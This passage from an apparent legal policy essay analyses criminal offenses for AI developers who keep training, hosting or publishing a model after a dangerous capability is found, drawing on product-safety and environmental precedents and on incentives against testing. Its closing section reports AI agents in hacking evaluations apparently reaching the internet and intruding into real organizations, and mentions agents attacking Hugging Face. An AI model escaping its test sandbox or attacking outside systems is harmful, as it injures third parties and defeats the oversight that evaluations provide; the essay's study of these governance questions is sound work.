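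A law giving a developer 24 hours to stop a training run would resemble the five-day registration deadline in *Toussie*. A prosecutor could argue that, unlike failing to register, training is something the company actively does every day. That argument is stronger against the company than against an executive whose only wrong was missing the deadline. If her offense was complete on the second day and she let an unsafe hosted service run for six years, the time limit for prosecuting her could expire while customers were still using the model.

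Congress can avoid a dispute over whether an offense is continuing by saying so in the statute. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, for instance, makes failure to register a continuing offense for as long as the failure exists. Without such language, courts are sometimes more willing to find a continuing duty in civil cases. In *United States v. Spectrum Brands* (2019), which concerned coffee makers with handles that broke, a federal appeals court held that the duty to report a dangerous product continued until the Consumer Product Safety Commission knew about the danger. Drafters of a criminal law shouldn't count on courts to read it the same way.

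One drawback of a continuing offense is that the period for prosecution stays open while the evidence gets older. A continuing offense also applies to people who arrive later. A new chief executive who learns of the finding in the service's fourth year would have to stop the service or commit the offense herself. This seems right, because she is making the same choice as her predecessor.

A developer that publishes a model's weights continues to release them for as long as the files stay on its website. The offense should end when the developer takes them down, even though copies remain in circulation, because otherwise the limitation period would never begin.

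### One offense or thousands

If each day were a separate crime with a maximum of five years in prison, 13 days of illegal training would expose the chief executive to 65 years. Counting each training step as a crime would be absurd, because at one step every 10 seconds, the same 13 days would contain more than 112,000 offenses.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *In re Snow* (1887). Prosecutors had brought three charges of unlawful cohabitation against Lorenzo Snow, a Mormon leader with several wives, one for each year of a period of about three years. The Court held that his conduct was a single continuous offense. It calculated that charging him by the week would have allowed 74 years in prison for an offense with a maximum of six months. Later courts have also tended to find fewer offenses when a statute is unclear, but Congress can authorize more by saying so.

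Counting by run and by release makes more sense. In the fictional case, that would give three offenses: the training after the deadline, the hosted release on day 75 and the publication of the weights on day 200. Each involves a separate decision and a different danger. Defining a run is harder. Restarting after a hardware failure shouldn't create another offense. But a developer that stops because of the finding and starts again a week later has made a new decision, so that restart should count as a new offense.

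Charging by run might produce fines too small to deter a company, which can't go to prison and may earn millions every day it delays stopping. Environmental law addresses this by keeping a single charge but letting the maximum fine grow by the day. Southern Union, a natural gas company, stored mercury in Rhode Island without a permit, under a statute allowing fines of up to $50,000 a day. On one count covering 762 days, the probation office calculated a maximum of $38.1 million. The trial judge set a $6 million fine and $12 million in community payments. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine, which in that case meant the number of days. An AI developer's logs would make that number easy to prove.

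Three more paragraphs in the illustrative clause would put these choices into effect:

A person who lets an existing training run or service continue commits no offense if it stops within 24 hours after that person learns of the finding. An offense continues until the activity stops or comes under approved safeguards. Each training run, period of internal use, release or transfer is one offense, however long it lasts, but a company's maximum fine increases with each day of the offense.

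### Danger without injury

This clause creates a pure conduct offense, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or even in danger. Drunk driving, likewise, is a crime even if the driver gets home safely on an empty road.

American environmental law has a middle category, called knowing endangerment. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a person commits this crime by handling hazardous waste illegally while knowing that doing so places "another person in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Clean Water Act has a similar crime for illegal discharges. Neither crime requires an injury, and both carry up to 15 years in prison, compared with three years for an ordinary knowing violation of the Clean Water Act.

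Prosecutors have used the waste law against executives who kept a dangerous business running. In *United States v. Hansen* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld convictions over a chemical plant in Georgia where contaminated wastewater had collected on the floors around the workers. Christian Hansen, who had run the company, was sentenced to nine years in prison.

The danger must also come from the conduct the statute forbids. John Borowski, the president of a Massachusetts company, had employees pour toxic plating chemicals into sinks that drained to a public treatment plant. The fumes endangered the employees, and a jury convicted him of knowing endangerment under the Clean Water Act. In *United States v. Borowski* (1992), an appeals court reversed the conviction because the danger arose at the sinks, before the chemicals reached the public sewer the law protected.

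Reckless endangerment would be very hard to prove before a release, and so would an AI offense that also required imminent danger. Even after the company publishes the weights on day 200, the victims might be unknown people harmed several years later. The word "imminent" describes the danger to a worker standing in toxic water much better than the danger from a file that a criminal may download next spring.

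Requiring actual danger would rightly exclude an executive who ignores a false alarm and so endangers nobody. The best approach is to copy the structure of the environmental statutes and create two offenses. The basic offense would punish proceeding after a finding, with a moderate maximum sentence. The more serious offense would require proof that the model really had the capability and that the defendant knew she was exposing other people to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. Leaving out the statutes' requirement that the danger be "imminent" would let this offense cover an open-weight release.

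To convict an individual of endangerment under the waste law, prosecutors must show what she herself knew or believed, and they can't attribute a colleague's knowledge to her. But they may use evidence that she took steps to shield herself from relevant information.

### Attempt and turning back

Suppose the chief executive approves publishing the weights, engineers upload the files and schedule the release for day 200, and the agency blocks it on day 199. Under the Model Penal Code, a person attempts a crime if she takes a substantial step toward it that strongly corroborates her criminal purpose. The scheduled upload would probably qualify, while a meeting to discuss possible release dates would not. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress would have to include attempts in the statute.

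Attempt liability would matter most if the offense were complete only on release. Under the 24-hour rule, an executive who lets a run continue either stops it in time or commits the full offense, which leaves little room for an attempt charge. It would be a mistake to charge her with attempt at hour 10 because she seemed unlikely to stop, since that would take away the grace period.

The Code gives a defense to a person who abandons an attempt completely and voluntarily. If the chief executive cancels the scheduled release because she has reconsidered the danger, she isn't guilty. She has no defense if she cancels because she has heard that inspectors are coming, or if she postpones the release until they lose interest. Federal courts have mostly refused to recognize this defense once a person has taken a substantial step, so the statute should provide it expressly to give people who have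 gone that far a good reason to cancel.

The incentive to stop disappears once the offense is complete, and merely intending to comply brings no legal benefit. Loh, for example, wrote in September 2012 that Gree USA would report, then said nothing to the Commission for almost six months. But an executive who lets a training run continue for three days and then stops it has done less harm than one who finishes it, and the law should give her a reason to stop on the third day. The Code similarly reduces kidnapping from a first-degree to a second-degree felony if the kidnapper voluntarily frees the victim alive and in a safe place before trial.

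An AI statute could lower the maximum sentence for a person who stopped the activity, secured the model and told the agency before the agency found out. For a first offense lasting a few days, it might replace prosecution with a civil penalty. The reduction should depend on whether stopping contained the danger. An executive can usually show this after halting a training run on day 50, but usually not after publishing the weights on day 200 and removing them on day 201.

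## Capabilities discovered after training or release

On day 47, the chief executive in the fictional case could act only on the dangerous capability described in the report. An outsider found a second dangerous capability on day 400, when the weights had been public for 200 days.

People may be able to do more with a model over time even if its weights stay the same. Users find better prompts, add new tools or pay for more computing time. Anyone who holds the weights can also train them further. A model that looked harmless in every test before release may therefore look dangerous two years later.

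### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7 percent with one set of supporting software and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

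A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness used memory features that OpenAI had designed for its models, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the second.

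Computing time mattered too. With the standard harness, Astra scored only 17.5 percent at its low reasoning setting. (It did better, at 35.2 percent, with no reasoning at all, so more thinking doesn't always help.)

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed those two settings without retraining the model, and the score rose to 38.3 percent. The company benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also suggest a similar effect.

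Further training can also greatly improve a model's capabilities with little data and computing time. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a published model on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The original model had solved 8 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and the new version solved 17. The examples came from a stronger Google model, and no such model might be available for a new kind of dangerous task.

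Scores on tests of biological or hacking skill may not improve as much as these did, but a test result is still best read as a minimum. If the threshold is 5 tasks out of 20 and a better harness could triple the score, a model that completes 2 tasks could exceed the threshold. A statute could require evaluators to use the developer's best harness, and could set the threshold somewhat below the level legislators consider dangerous.

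Before publishing weights, a developer should also try training the model to be dangerous, because anyone who downloads the weights will be able to do the same. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, published in 2025, training it to do as well as possible on biological and hacking tasks (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. This is good evidence of what the model could do with 2025 training methods, but weaker evidence of what it could do with the methods available in 2028.

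### What the offense can demand at each stage

When a dangerous capability comes to light late, the law can require a developer to do only what is still in its power.

| Where the model is | What the developer still controls | What the law can require |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Every copy, unless someone has stolen one | Stop using and training it, or get safeguards approved |
| Hosted service | Every copy and every customer's access | The same, and restrict or suspend customers' access |
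| Weights held by partners | Its own copies and its contracts | Also tell the partners, suspend their licenses and demand deletion |
| Public weights | Its own copies, its website and its future models | Also withdraw the official files, warn the agency and halt derived versions |

If a company has kept a model internal, discovering a dangerous capability on day 400 is much like discovering it on day 40. A hosted service is harder to stop because thousands of businesses may depend on it by then. Approved safeguards would help because the developer could block hazardous requests and keep the rest of the service running.

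A partner with its own copy of the weights can ignore an instruction to stop. The developer shouldn't be guilty of that refusal, because it can't access the partner's computers. The partner has authority over its copy, so under the illustrative clause it commits the offense itself if it learns of the finding and continues without approved safeguards. The statute could also forbid developers to hand over weights unless the contract lets them suspend use and demand deletion. But contracts don't prevent leaks. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly online.

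A developer can't recall public weights because every copy works without the original. A person can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, and the developer can't switch it off, change it or find out who has it. A carmaker can recall a defective car much more easily because it can trace most owners through registration records. Car owners also want the repair because the defect endangers them, whereas some people will keep a dangerous model because it is dangerous.

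The developer can at least withdraw the official files. This takes little effort and makes casual downloads harder, though a determined criminal will find another copy. Websites that host other copies have authority over those copies, so they would also have to remove them once they learned of the finding.

Public warnings need more care, because if a developer announces that a free model can help make a pathogen, criminals learn which model to download. The developer should first tell the agency and those who can block the harm, such as companies that make DNA to order or the owners of vulnerable software. The agency can then decide what to tell the public.

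The finding covers later versions derived from the model, but not a successor that the company trains from scratch. If the company uses similar data and methods, the successor may well have the same capability. A legislature could close this gap by requiring the company to pause the successor and test it for that capability.

### The Pinto prosecution

In *State v. Ford Motor Company*, Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over a danger in Pintos it had sold years before. On August 10, 1978, a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed three teenagers, Judy, Lynn and Donna Ulrich. Ford had announced a recall that June to repair the fuel tanks of older Pintos, but the family didn't receive a notice until early 1979, according to *Fatal Ford Pinto crash in Indiana*. A grand jury indicted the company on September 13,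 1978, according to *Corporate Homicide*.

The dates made it hard for the prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, to base his case on the car's design. Ford had built the car by 1973, and Indiana's new penal code took effect on October 1, 1977, according to Good in *Criminal Law and Procedure*. The trial tested a 1977 law that allowed prosecutors to charge corporations with crimes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge rules that verdict in Pinto case is up to jury*. Punishing Ford for the design would have meant applying the new law to old conduct, so the prosecution had to concentrate on Ford's failure to warn owners or repair their cars in the summer of 1978, after the law had changed.

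The judge narrowed the question to whether Ford had been reckless in carrying out the recall too slowly over 41 days, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017). The period apparently ran from July 1, 1978, when an amendment extended the state's criminal law to omissions, to the day of the crash. Ford had begun the recall before that period, which made it harder to portray the company as indifferent.

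The judge also limited the prosecution to evidence about 1973 Pintos, which kept out much of Cosentino's material, according to Time's *For Ford, for Petersen—and for victory in a Pinto trial*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reports that the judge conceded he may have admitted evidence he should have excluded. He then refused to admit documents that Cosentino considered crucial.

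The two sides also disagreed about the speed of the collision. Prosecution witnesses described an impact at no more than 35 miles per hour, which Cosentino said a fuel tank should survive. Two defense witnesses said Judy Ulrich had told them before she died that her car was stationary. On that account, the van hit it at about 50 miles per hour, and Ford's lawyer argued that no small car could have withstood the impact.

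Time reported that only four of the 12 jurors seemed convinced by the prosecution when they began deliberating. On March 13, 1980, after 25 hours of deliberation, the jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide. Jurors thought Ford had been negligent but not criminal, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto*. If convicted, Ford would have faced a maximum fine of $30,000. Even so, *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (Becker, Jipson and Bruce, 2002) concluded from interviews with 22 participants and observers that the case had a lasting influence on corporate liability.

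In *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980), the law professor Richard Epstein argued that prosecutors should never have brought the case against Ford. He wrote that federal officials' decision in 1978 that the car needed a recall didn't prove what Ford's engineers had believed in 1973. He is right about the design, and his argument applies equally to an AI developer's first release of a model that later turns out to be dangerous. The argument is much weaker against a charge of failing to warn in 1978, because Ford knew about the recall.

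Epstein also objected that a manufacturer has no fair notice if a jury is free to decide how safe a car must be. A duty to act "quickly enough" has the same problem. The Pinto jurors had to judge whether a recall of more than a million cars was too slow to be lawful, with no fixed deadline to measure it against. If an AI statute requires a developer to withdraw its official files within 24 hours of a finding, jurors need only compare two times in the company's logs.

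Under a proceeding offense, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the model caused a death, so they would also avoid a dispute like the one over collision speed in the Ford Pinto trial. A developer couldn't keep tests of an earlier checkpoint out of evidence, as Ford did with tests of older Pintos, because under the illustrative clause a finding carries over to later versions.

### Models older than the law

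The U.S. Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass ex post facto laws, which include laws that make conduct a crime or increase its punishment after the fact. The European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar ban. A creation offense therefore couldn't apply to models that developers had finished training before it took effect. It could ban training those models further, and a separate law could ban possessing or using them.

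The U.S. Supreme Court gave the reason in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). Sig Samuels of De Kalb County, Georgia, had lawfully bought whiskey, wine and beer to drink at home, most of it before 1907 and the rest before 1915. In 1917, Georgia banned possession even for home use. A deputy sheriff seized the collection in 1922, and Samuels sued to get it back. Chief Justice William Howard Taft rejected the claim that the law was retroactive, writing that its penalty was "for continuing to possess the liquor after the enactment of the law."

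Georgia had not prosecuted Samuels, so the Court did not have to uphold a conviction. But he had directly challenged the law as ex post facto, and the Court's reasoning fits a criminal case well. Justice Pierce Butler dissented on other grounds, arguing that destroying a temperate man's private supply of liquor did nothing to protect the public. That argument would be weak for a model that helps people make biological weapons. It might be stronger for an old model if everyone could already download a more capable one.

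Some developers might hurry to finish a model after a law passes but before it takes effect. In *Barbour v. Georgia* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state did not violate due process by banning possession of liquor that a person had acquired during that interval. A developer who finished a model in that interval would have had fair notice.

Suppose the proceeding offense takes effect on day 300 of the fictional case. A prosecutor can't charge the company for continuing training after day 47, launching the hosted service on day 75, or publishing the weights on day 200. But if the service is still running and the official files are still online on day 300, the company is continuing to use and release the model, and it has had a finding since day 43. From day 300, it must stop both activities or have approved safeguards for them, which is hardly possible for the public files.

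The statute should say that findings made before it takes effect count, so that developers can't claim they are free to ignore them. It should also take effect a few months after enactment. Otherwise a company could be committing a crime as soon as the law passed, while still waiting for a decision from an agency that had only just begun to accept applications.

### How long the developer must keep looking

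A duty to respond to new findings achieves little if no one keeps testing the model after release. A developer should keep testing a model for as long as it uses, hosts or licenses it, perhaps every six months and whenever a much better harness or training method becomes available. During that time, the developer is earning money or getting work from the model and can still act on what it learns.

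It is harder to decide how long a developer must keep testing a model whose weights are public, because people may run it for decades. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act generally requires makers of software and connected devices to deal with security flaws for at least five years. American carmakers must repair safety defects for free for 15 years after a car's first sale. For an AI model, five years of active testing seems long enough, since newer models will probably have made the old one much less useful to criminals by then. That is a guess, and cheaper computers could put an old but dangerous model within reach of more people. After five years, the developer should still have to respond to evidence that others bring.

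Outsiders will probably make many of the late discoveries. Amazon researchers, for example, found the weakness that led to the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But outside claims vary in quality. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. The company is promoting its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. If a claim like this concerned biological weapons, the developer shouldn't be allowed to ignore it, but a blog post alone shouldn't force the developer to shut down a service.

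Under the illustrative clause, an outsider's discovery is a qualifying finding only if the developer or a registered evaluator confirms it in writing. A developer could exploit this by never replying. The statute should therefore require the developer to forward a credible report to the agency within 24 hours and assess it within 10 days, the usual limit for investigations under the product safety rules. The agency could send the same evidence to a registered evaluator, whose determination would count whether or not the developer agreed. The outsider also needs legal protection for reporting and a way to report privately, without publishing instructions.

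If a developer sells a model, the duties should pass to the buyer along with the weights. American law doesn't guarantee this, because a company that buys another's assets normally doesn't take on its liabilities. In 2009, a new company bought most of General Motors' assets out of bankruptcy and agreed to handle safety recalls for cars the old company had built. By 2012, some of its staff knew that a faulty ignition switch could disable the airbags, but it didn't begin a recall until 2014. In 2015, it agreed to pay $900 million to settle federal criminal charges that it had hidden the defect.

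The statute should require anyone who sells a model to give the buyer every evaluation report, because the buyer can't act on a finding it hasn't seen. The seller should also have to tell the agency who now controls the model. Selling a model after a finding counts as a transfer, so the seller would also need approved safeguards for the sale.

If a developer closes, nobody is left to respond when an outsider reports a dangerous capability. If it goes bankrupt, the official who sells its property might also sell the weights to the highest bidder. The law could require a closing company to deliver its weights and test records to the agency. A bond that the developer posts before publishing a model could pay a registered evaluator to continue the testing and handle outside reports. American strip-mining companies already post bonds before they dig, so that regulators can pay to restore the land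 if the company doesn't.

### Days 200 and 400

If the proceeding offense was in force from the beginning, publishing the weights on day 200 was a crime because the company knew of the first capability. The discovery on day 400 doesn't make that crime worse, because nobody at the company knew about the second capability when it published the weights.

Suppose the outsider sends her evidence to the company and the agency on day 400, and a registered evaluator confirms it on day 405. If the company's leaders learn of the determination that day, they have until day 406 to stop the hosted service and any internal use, or bring them under approved safeguards. An earlier approval for the first capability wouldn't be enough, since a filter for hacking requests may not block questions about pathogens. The company must also remove the official files if they are still online, stop work on derived versions,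 and warn any partners. If it does all this, it commits no new offense, even though strangers keep using their copies.

The result would be less satisfying if the tests on days 40 and 43 had found nothing. The company would have published the weights lawfully, and if it responded properly after day 400, nobody would have committed a proceeding offense. The danger to the public from the second capability would be the same. The company could be convicted of a creation offense that had no mental element, but a conviction wouldn't retrieve the weights either.

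For open-weight models, most of the protection has to come before publication. A legislature could require better tests, and could also require developers to offer a model as a hosted service for a fixed period before publishing its weights, so that outsiders can probe it while the company can still withdraw it. In the fictional case, the hosted period lasted 125 days, from day 75 to day 200. The second capability came to light 325 days after the hosted release, so a six-month period would have been too short. A one-year period would have been just long enough, but it might not have helped, because the outsider may have found the capability only by retraining the published weights.

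## Whether the offense rewards developers for not testing

Suppose the company in the fictional case had canceled the test on day 40 and never called in the outside evaluator. There would have been no finding, and no report for the chief executive to read on day 47. The company could have finished training and released the same dangerous model without committing a proceeding offense. If guilt requires knowledge, a developer that does not know about the danger has a defense, so a developer's easiest way to avoid prosecution may be to learn less about its models.

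The objection is serious because everyone else depends on those tests too. A law that discouraged testing could leave the public with less warning than it had before. It would also put the most legal risk on the developers that test most thoroughly.

### Ways of not knowing

Few large developers would stop testing entirely, because they need test results to improve and sell their models. A company that advertises its model's programming skill will also learn something about the model's hacking skill. It has much less commercial reason to find out whether the model can help somebody grow a pathogen, so deliberate ignorance is a bigger worry in biology than in hacking.

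A developer can also test weakly, by using easy tasks, putting little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, or testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests. In an early 2025 review, Bowen and colleagues found that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. Meta's public account of whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was a single vague sentence. Those companies were not trying to avoid criminal liability, since no such law existed. Some newer reports, such as the one on GPT-6 Astra, are far more detailed. But a developer that wanted to avoid a finding could use the same methods, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had tested weakly on purpose or out of haste.

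A developer could also run a good test and write nothing down. Engineers could read the score on a screen and discuss it by phone. This could get around the illustrative clause, because a qualifying finding has to be a written determination. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued.

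Finally, a company could have its lawyers commission the tests and then claim attorney-client privilege over the reports, but this protection would be limited. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a prosecutor could still ask the engineer what the model scored. The privilege also does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime. Even so, arguments over privilege could delay an investigation for months, and an executive who had heard only a lawyer's cautious summary could dispute how much she knew.

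### What a test is worth to the developer

A simple example shows when a developer profits from not testing. Suppose releasing a model is worth $1 billion to the developer, and the model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. A test costs $5 million. If the developer releases the model untested and it has the capability, the developer expects to pay $200 million in damages. Safeguards that make the model safe to release cost $100 million.

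| Developer's choice | Calculation | Expected value ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 1,000 − (10% × 200) | 980 |
| Test, and stop if the model has the capability | (90% × 1,000) − 5 | 895 |
| Test, and add safeguards if the model has the capability | 1,000 − (10% × 100) − 5 | 985 |

The developer is $85 million better off not testing if the law requires a full stop after a finding, but $5 million better off testing if the law allows release with safeguards.

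The calculation assumes that the test is always right, that safeguards remove all liability, that a harmless model creates no liability, and that the developer cares only about average profit. It also assumes that a developer that tests will then obey the law, which is doubtful under a full-stop rule. Once the developer has found the capability, stopping is worth nothing and releasing the model anyway is worth $800 million after damages, so a purely self-interested company would stop only if the expected criminal penalty were above $800 million.

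A legislature could pair the full-stop rule with a duty to test, but the expected penalty for breaking that duty would have to exceed $85 million. If inspectors caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $340 million.

The problem gets worse as the danger grows. At a 50 percent chance of the capability, the developer under a full-stop rule gains $405 million by not testing. With safeguards allowed, the same increase in danger makes testing more attractive, and its advantage rises from $5 million to $45 million. In general, testing pays under the safeguards rule when

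chance of the capability × (damages − cost of safeguards) > cost of the test.

With these figures, the developer would stop testing if safeguards cost more than $150 million or the chance of the capability fell below 5 percent.

The formula also shows a weakness in the safeguards version of the offense. Testing can pay only if safeguards cost less than the expected damages. But then a developer that found the capability would add safeguards to save money, even without criminal law. If safeguards cost more than the expected damages, the offense would change what a developer does after finding the capability, but the developer would have no reason to test for it. So in this simple model, the offense never improves a developer's behavior on its own.

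In the model, a full-stop rule is worse than no criminal law. Without a criminal law, the developer would test and add safeguards, an outcome valued at $985 million. The full-stop rule makes that combination illegal, so the developer skips the test and releases the AI model without safeguards.

Real companies differ from this one in ways that give the offense more chances to change behavior. They test for commercial reasons, outsiders send them findings they didn't ask for, and executives may push a release that is bad for the company but good for their bonuses. But if a developer would otherwise prefer not to know what its models can do, the law also needs a way to make it test.

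### Economists on information and liability

The economist Steven Shavell studied this problem for ordinary accidents in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) and found that strict liability gives an injurer the right incentive to learn about risks. Suppose a dangerous model would do $5,000 million of harm on average and the developer had to pay for all of it. Releasing the model untested would then be worth only $500 million, so the developer would test even under a full-stop rule. The developer in the example above doesn't test because it expects to pay just $200 million.

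Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* summarizes Shavell's results, which show that a negligence rule's effect on an injurer's incentive to learn about risk depends partly on whether courts consider its decision to stay uninformed as well as the care it took. American courts can find that decision negligent even if everyone in the industry does the same. Kierans and colleagues recount a 1932 ruling that a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by having no working radio receiver aboard, although tugs commonly had none. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for skipping a test that its rivals also skip.

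Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the analysis and find that it can make learning about a risk unattractive. In the example, an untested developer could insure itself for about $20 million and be sure of $980 million. If it tests under the safeguards rule, it has a 90 percent chance of $995 million and a 10 percent chance of $895 million. Testing yields more on average, but a cautious company might still prefer the certain $980 million. Their analysis doesn't cover penalties that nobody can insure against, such as prison.

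Requiring companies to disclose what they learn about their products' risks can also discourage them from investigating those risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled companies that can pay to discover how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish only its favorable findings. Customers will be suspicious when a company discloses nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never did the research. Mandatory disclosure forces the company to reveal bad results too, which makes research less valuable to it. Because mandatory disclosure informs customers but discourages research, either rule can be better for society.

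In the paper's model, a company loses some of its sales after bad news, whereas under a full-stop rule the developer loses all of them, so the rule should discourage testing more strongly. But the paper is about information that helps customers decide what to buy, and the likely victims of a biological weapon are not the developer's customers. Those victims would not benefit from the developer's silence, so the paper's argument for tolerating silence is weaker here.

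*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) describes a related problem with corporate crime. When a company watches its employees more closely, it prevents some crimes but makes the rest easier to prove against it. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of crimes from ten to six but raises the chance that prosecutors learn of each one from 10 to 50 percent. With a fine of $10 million per crime, the company's expected fines rise from $10 million to $30 million, so it prefers not to monitor.

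Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, propose high penalties for companies, with a large reduction for those that monitor, investigate and report. Companies that do all of this would still pay for the harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. The proposal suits AI well, since the reduction gives developers a reason to test for dangerous capabilities. An offense of proceeding after a dangerous capability is found also gives companies less reason to avoid looking than the corporate crimes Arlen had in mind, because a test of a new model uncovers only a danger, while an internal investigation may uncover a crime that has already happened.

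### Choosing not to know in the laboratory

Experiments confirm that people sometimes avoid information that would make selfishness uncomfortable. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked students to choose between two payments: $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. When the students could see all the amounts, 74 percent chose the equal payment.

Other choosers saw only their own payments. The stranger's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, and the chooser could find out which for free by clicking a button. About 44 percent didn't click. Among the 16 people whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, the share choosing fairly fell to about 38 percent. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough.

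Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this type, covering 6,531 participants. On average, 40 percent avoided the free information. Unselfish choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to get the information than when they received it automatically.

In an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), a third person could punish someone whose choice had caused an unfair result. Choosers who had stayed ignorant of the result were punished less than those who had caused it knowingly, but more than those who had no chance to find out. If jurors think the same way, avoiding a test would help a developer at trial, but they would still blame it more than a developer that had no way to learn of the danger.

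Participants in these experiments avoided information when a dollar was at stake and they faced no legal penalty. A developer could have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. But the participants acted alone, and nobody else needed the information. A company has engineers who want the results for their own work, and some of them care about the danger. The experiments make it plausible that an executive would prefer not to ask, but they don't show how often a whole company would remain ignorant.

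### Self-audits by polluters

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. Factories can find their own violations more cheaply than inspectors can, but they may hesitate to look if a prosecutor could use the records. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would waive the punitive part of civil fines for companies that found violations through systematic audits, reported them promptly, fixed them and met several other conditions. For violations found in other ways, it would reduce that part by 75 percent. It also said it would generally not recommend criminal charges. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

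Companies disclosed many violations, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) concluded that the typical one was relatively minor. Compared with violations found by ordinary enforcement, the disclosed ones more often involved paperwork and less often involved emissions. Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency seems to work better when companies also expect to be caught.

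These studies mostly measure disclosure, and a company that disclosed a violation could have been auditing anyway. In a Price Waterhouse survey that the EPA cited in 1995, more than 90 percent of the companies that audited said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did. That reason is weaker for an AI developer, because no federal inspector routinely runs the tests the developer would run.

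Many states went further and made audit reports privileged. Arlen and Kraakman report that at least 18 states had some form of environmental audit privilege by the end of 1996, and conclude that these privileges did not create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Such a privilege would be especially unsuitable for a proceeding offense, because it would hide the finding that triggers the duty to stop.

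### Chemical companies and the studies they kept

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 imposes a duty much like one to report a qualifying finding. A company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately tell the EPA. The agency suspected that many companies hadn't complied, and in 1991 it offered them reduced penalties if they searched their files for unreported studies. They would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects on people and $6,000 for most others, up to $1 million per company. About 120 companies took part and handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

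This was a success for limited amnesties, but also a sign that the duty had worked poorly for its first 15 years. The companies had done the research and withheld it, in some cases perhaps because they disagreed about what counted as a substantial risk. A fixed penalty made it cheaper to hand over a borderline study than to argue about it.

DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, is the best-known violation. The EPA alleged that DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and knew by 1991 that the chemical had contaminated drinking water near its West Virginia plant. A lawyer suing the company gave the agency important documents two decades after the first discovery. In 2005 DuPont settled for $16.5 million, including $6.25 million for environmental projects and a $10.25 million penalty, without admitting liability. It was then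 the largest civil administrative penalty in the EPA's history, but it came to less than one day of DuPont's sales.

The law was also much better at requiring reports than research. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had ordered testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. The EPA had reported in 1998 that 43 percent of the chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities had no publicly available results from basic toxicity tests. Testing is expensive and some results were private, so the reporting duty doesn't fully explain the gaps in public data. But an AI law that copied this duty without also requiring testing would probably lead to the same combination of hidden results and missing tests.

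### Anthropic's old transcripts

An AI developer can also have evidence that nobody has read. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all such tests that day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three intrusions into real organizations, in six of 141,006 runs.

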